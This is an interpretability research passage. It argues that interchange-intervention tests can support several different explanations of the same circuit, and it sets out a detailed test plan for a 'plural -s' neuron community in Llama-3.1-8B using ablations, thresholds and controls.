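Even a perfect score on interchange interventions may not identify a single explanation. For example, suppose a network has three on/off inputs, a, b and c, and computes whether an odd number of them are on. It has two hidden units. Unit u is on when exactly one of a and b is on, and unit v is on when exactly one of b and c is on. The network outputs "odd" when an odd number of u, v and b are on, which is always correct.

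One researcher proposes that the network first combines a and b in unit u, then combines the result with c. To test this, she sets u to the value it takes on another input. If she is right, the output should be "odd" when exactly one of u and c is on, and this holds in every test. A second researcher proposes that the network first combines b and c in unit v, then combines the result with a. He changes v, and his predictions are also correct every time. Both explanations pass all their tests, although they describe different steps in a different order and neither is how the network works.

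We can test each explanation by changing the unit it leaves out, which should not affect the output. The first explanation leaves out v, but changing v flips the output. Changing u refutes the second explanation in the same way. Each researcher had checked that their own unit affected the output as predicted, but not that the other unit had no effect.

Real networks show a milder version of this problem. In Shilov and colleagues' "an" community, either of two pairs of neurons is enough to preserve most of the prediction. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either pair, depending on the threshold and where the search started. Either result would be correct about sufficiency, but calling it "the circuit" would wrongly imply that it was the only one.

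### How much this matters

One could object that this standard is too high, because a label that tells people what will happen when they change a module is useful even if another account would do as well. Peel and colleagues make the related point that the best way to group a network into communities depends on the purpose, and that community detection is useful even though its answers aren't unique. People can use Deng and colleagues' modules to make a model answer questions about Nigeria instead of China without knowing how the modules' features interact. In the example with the switches, either researcher could control the output perfectly.

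I find this convincing for steering. A label is good enough if it predicts the result of the intervention people will actually use, on the kind of input they will use it on. If we required a complete and unique mechanism before using a label, we would also have to reject most of what biologists say about genes.

An account that is good enough for producing a behaviour can be much too narrow for preventing it. If someone finds that the neurons in layers 14 and 5 are sufficient for "an" and deletes them to remove the behaviour, the other four members make up for most of the loss. Anyone who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model therefore needs to know which other components can produce it. Combined interventions are risky for a similar reason. If the experimenter changes u and v together, both explanations of the switches can fail.

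How much evidence a label needs depends on its wording and its use. "Active on texts about Texas" only needs testing on new texts. "Makes the model treat the state as Texas" needs swap experiments and controls. "Looks up the state and passes it to the features that name its capital" needs those and tests of the connections to those features.

### A test plan for "plural -s"

The community of nine neurons that Shilov and colleagues describe as detecting the plural *-s* would make a good trial. The neurons lie in the first seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of removing them after "some NGOs" fits the label, but it fits at least two others as well. The researcher should write down all three, with their predictions, before running anything:

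| Prompt | "Plural nouns" | "Plural ending *-s*" | "Final letter *s*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs | Shift to singular | Shift to singular | Shift to singular |
| The children | Shift to singular | No effect | No effect |
| The bus | No effect | No effect | Shift to singular |
| The dog | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Each row represents about 200 new prompts with different nouns and subjects. The first row should include both single-token plurals and plurals whose *-s* is a separate token, because the neurons may respond only to the separate *-s*.

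The main measure could be D = ln [p(are) / p(is)] for the next word. If ablation changes p(are) from 0.8 to 0.3 and p(is) from 0.2 to 0.7, D falls from 1.39 to −0.85, a drop of 2.23. KL divergence is also worth recording, but it doesn't show which verb became more likely, which the labels predict.

Researchers need to define "no effect", since no ablation leaves a prediction exactly unchanged. Friedman and Song faced this problem when they looked for features that changed after they edited a fact. When they counted every feature whose activity increased, they included 96.2 percent of the graph. They then measured the changes on prompts about facts they hadn't edited, and counted only features that changed by more than the 99th percentile of those changes, which left 14.0 percent.

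The researcher can set a threshold the same way here, by ablating the nine neurons on 1,000 singular prompts like "The dog" and taking the 99th percentile of the drop in D. If the module has no effect on words like "bus", about two of the 200 prompts in that row should exceed the threshold by chance. Seven or more would do so only about 0.4 percent of the time, so that result would count against "plural ending *-s*". If the ablation does general damage, the threshold will be high and the prompts about dogs will be less likely to exceed it, as they should be.

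As a control, the researcher repeats the ablation with 99 shuffled communities that have the same number of neurons in each layer. If the real community has the largest effect on "dogs", the p-value is 0.01. Ablating another labelled community, such as the one for adverbs in *-ly*, should have no effect on any row. Repeating these tests with both zero and mean ablation would show whether the result depends on the replacement value.

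The researcher next runs an interchange intervention at normal strength, copying the nine activations from "The dogs" into "The dog". D should rise. If the label is "plural ending *-s*", copying the activations from "The children" or "The bus" should do nothing. If copying from "The dogs" raises D only after the researcher multiplies the activations by 20, the neurons can push the model towards a plural verb, but they probably don't do it alone in ordinary text.

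A module of nine neurons has 512 possible subsets, few enough to test them all on 100 prompts. This would identify neurons that contribute nothing, which should lose the label, and neurons that can replace each other. Testing sufficiency requires a separate run, along with Shilov and colleagues' check for layer necessity.

The labels discussed so far say what the neurons detect. Testing a stronger label, "passes the subject's number to the verb", requires longer prompts, such as "The dogs in the yard". The researcher must now ablate the neurons at "dogs", several tokens before the verb, a position Shilov and colleagues didn't test. D should still fall. Some attention heads must carry the information forward, so the researcher picks the most likely ones and holds their outputs at the original values during the ablation. If those heads carry the information, most of the drop in D should disappear,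 and holding the same number of other heads fixed should make little difference.

In the last case, the stronger label predicts no effect. The subject of "The dog near the cars" is singular, and the plural *-s* belongs to another noun, so ablating the nine neurons at "cars" should not change the choice between "is" and "are". If D falls anyway, the neurons let any nearby plural noun affect the verb, and the word "subject" does not belong in the label.
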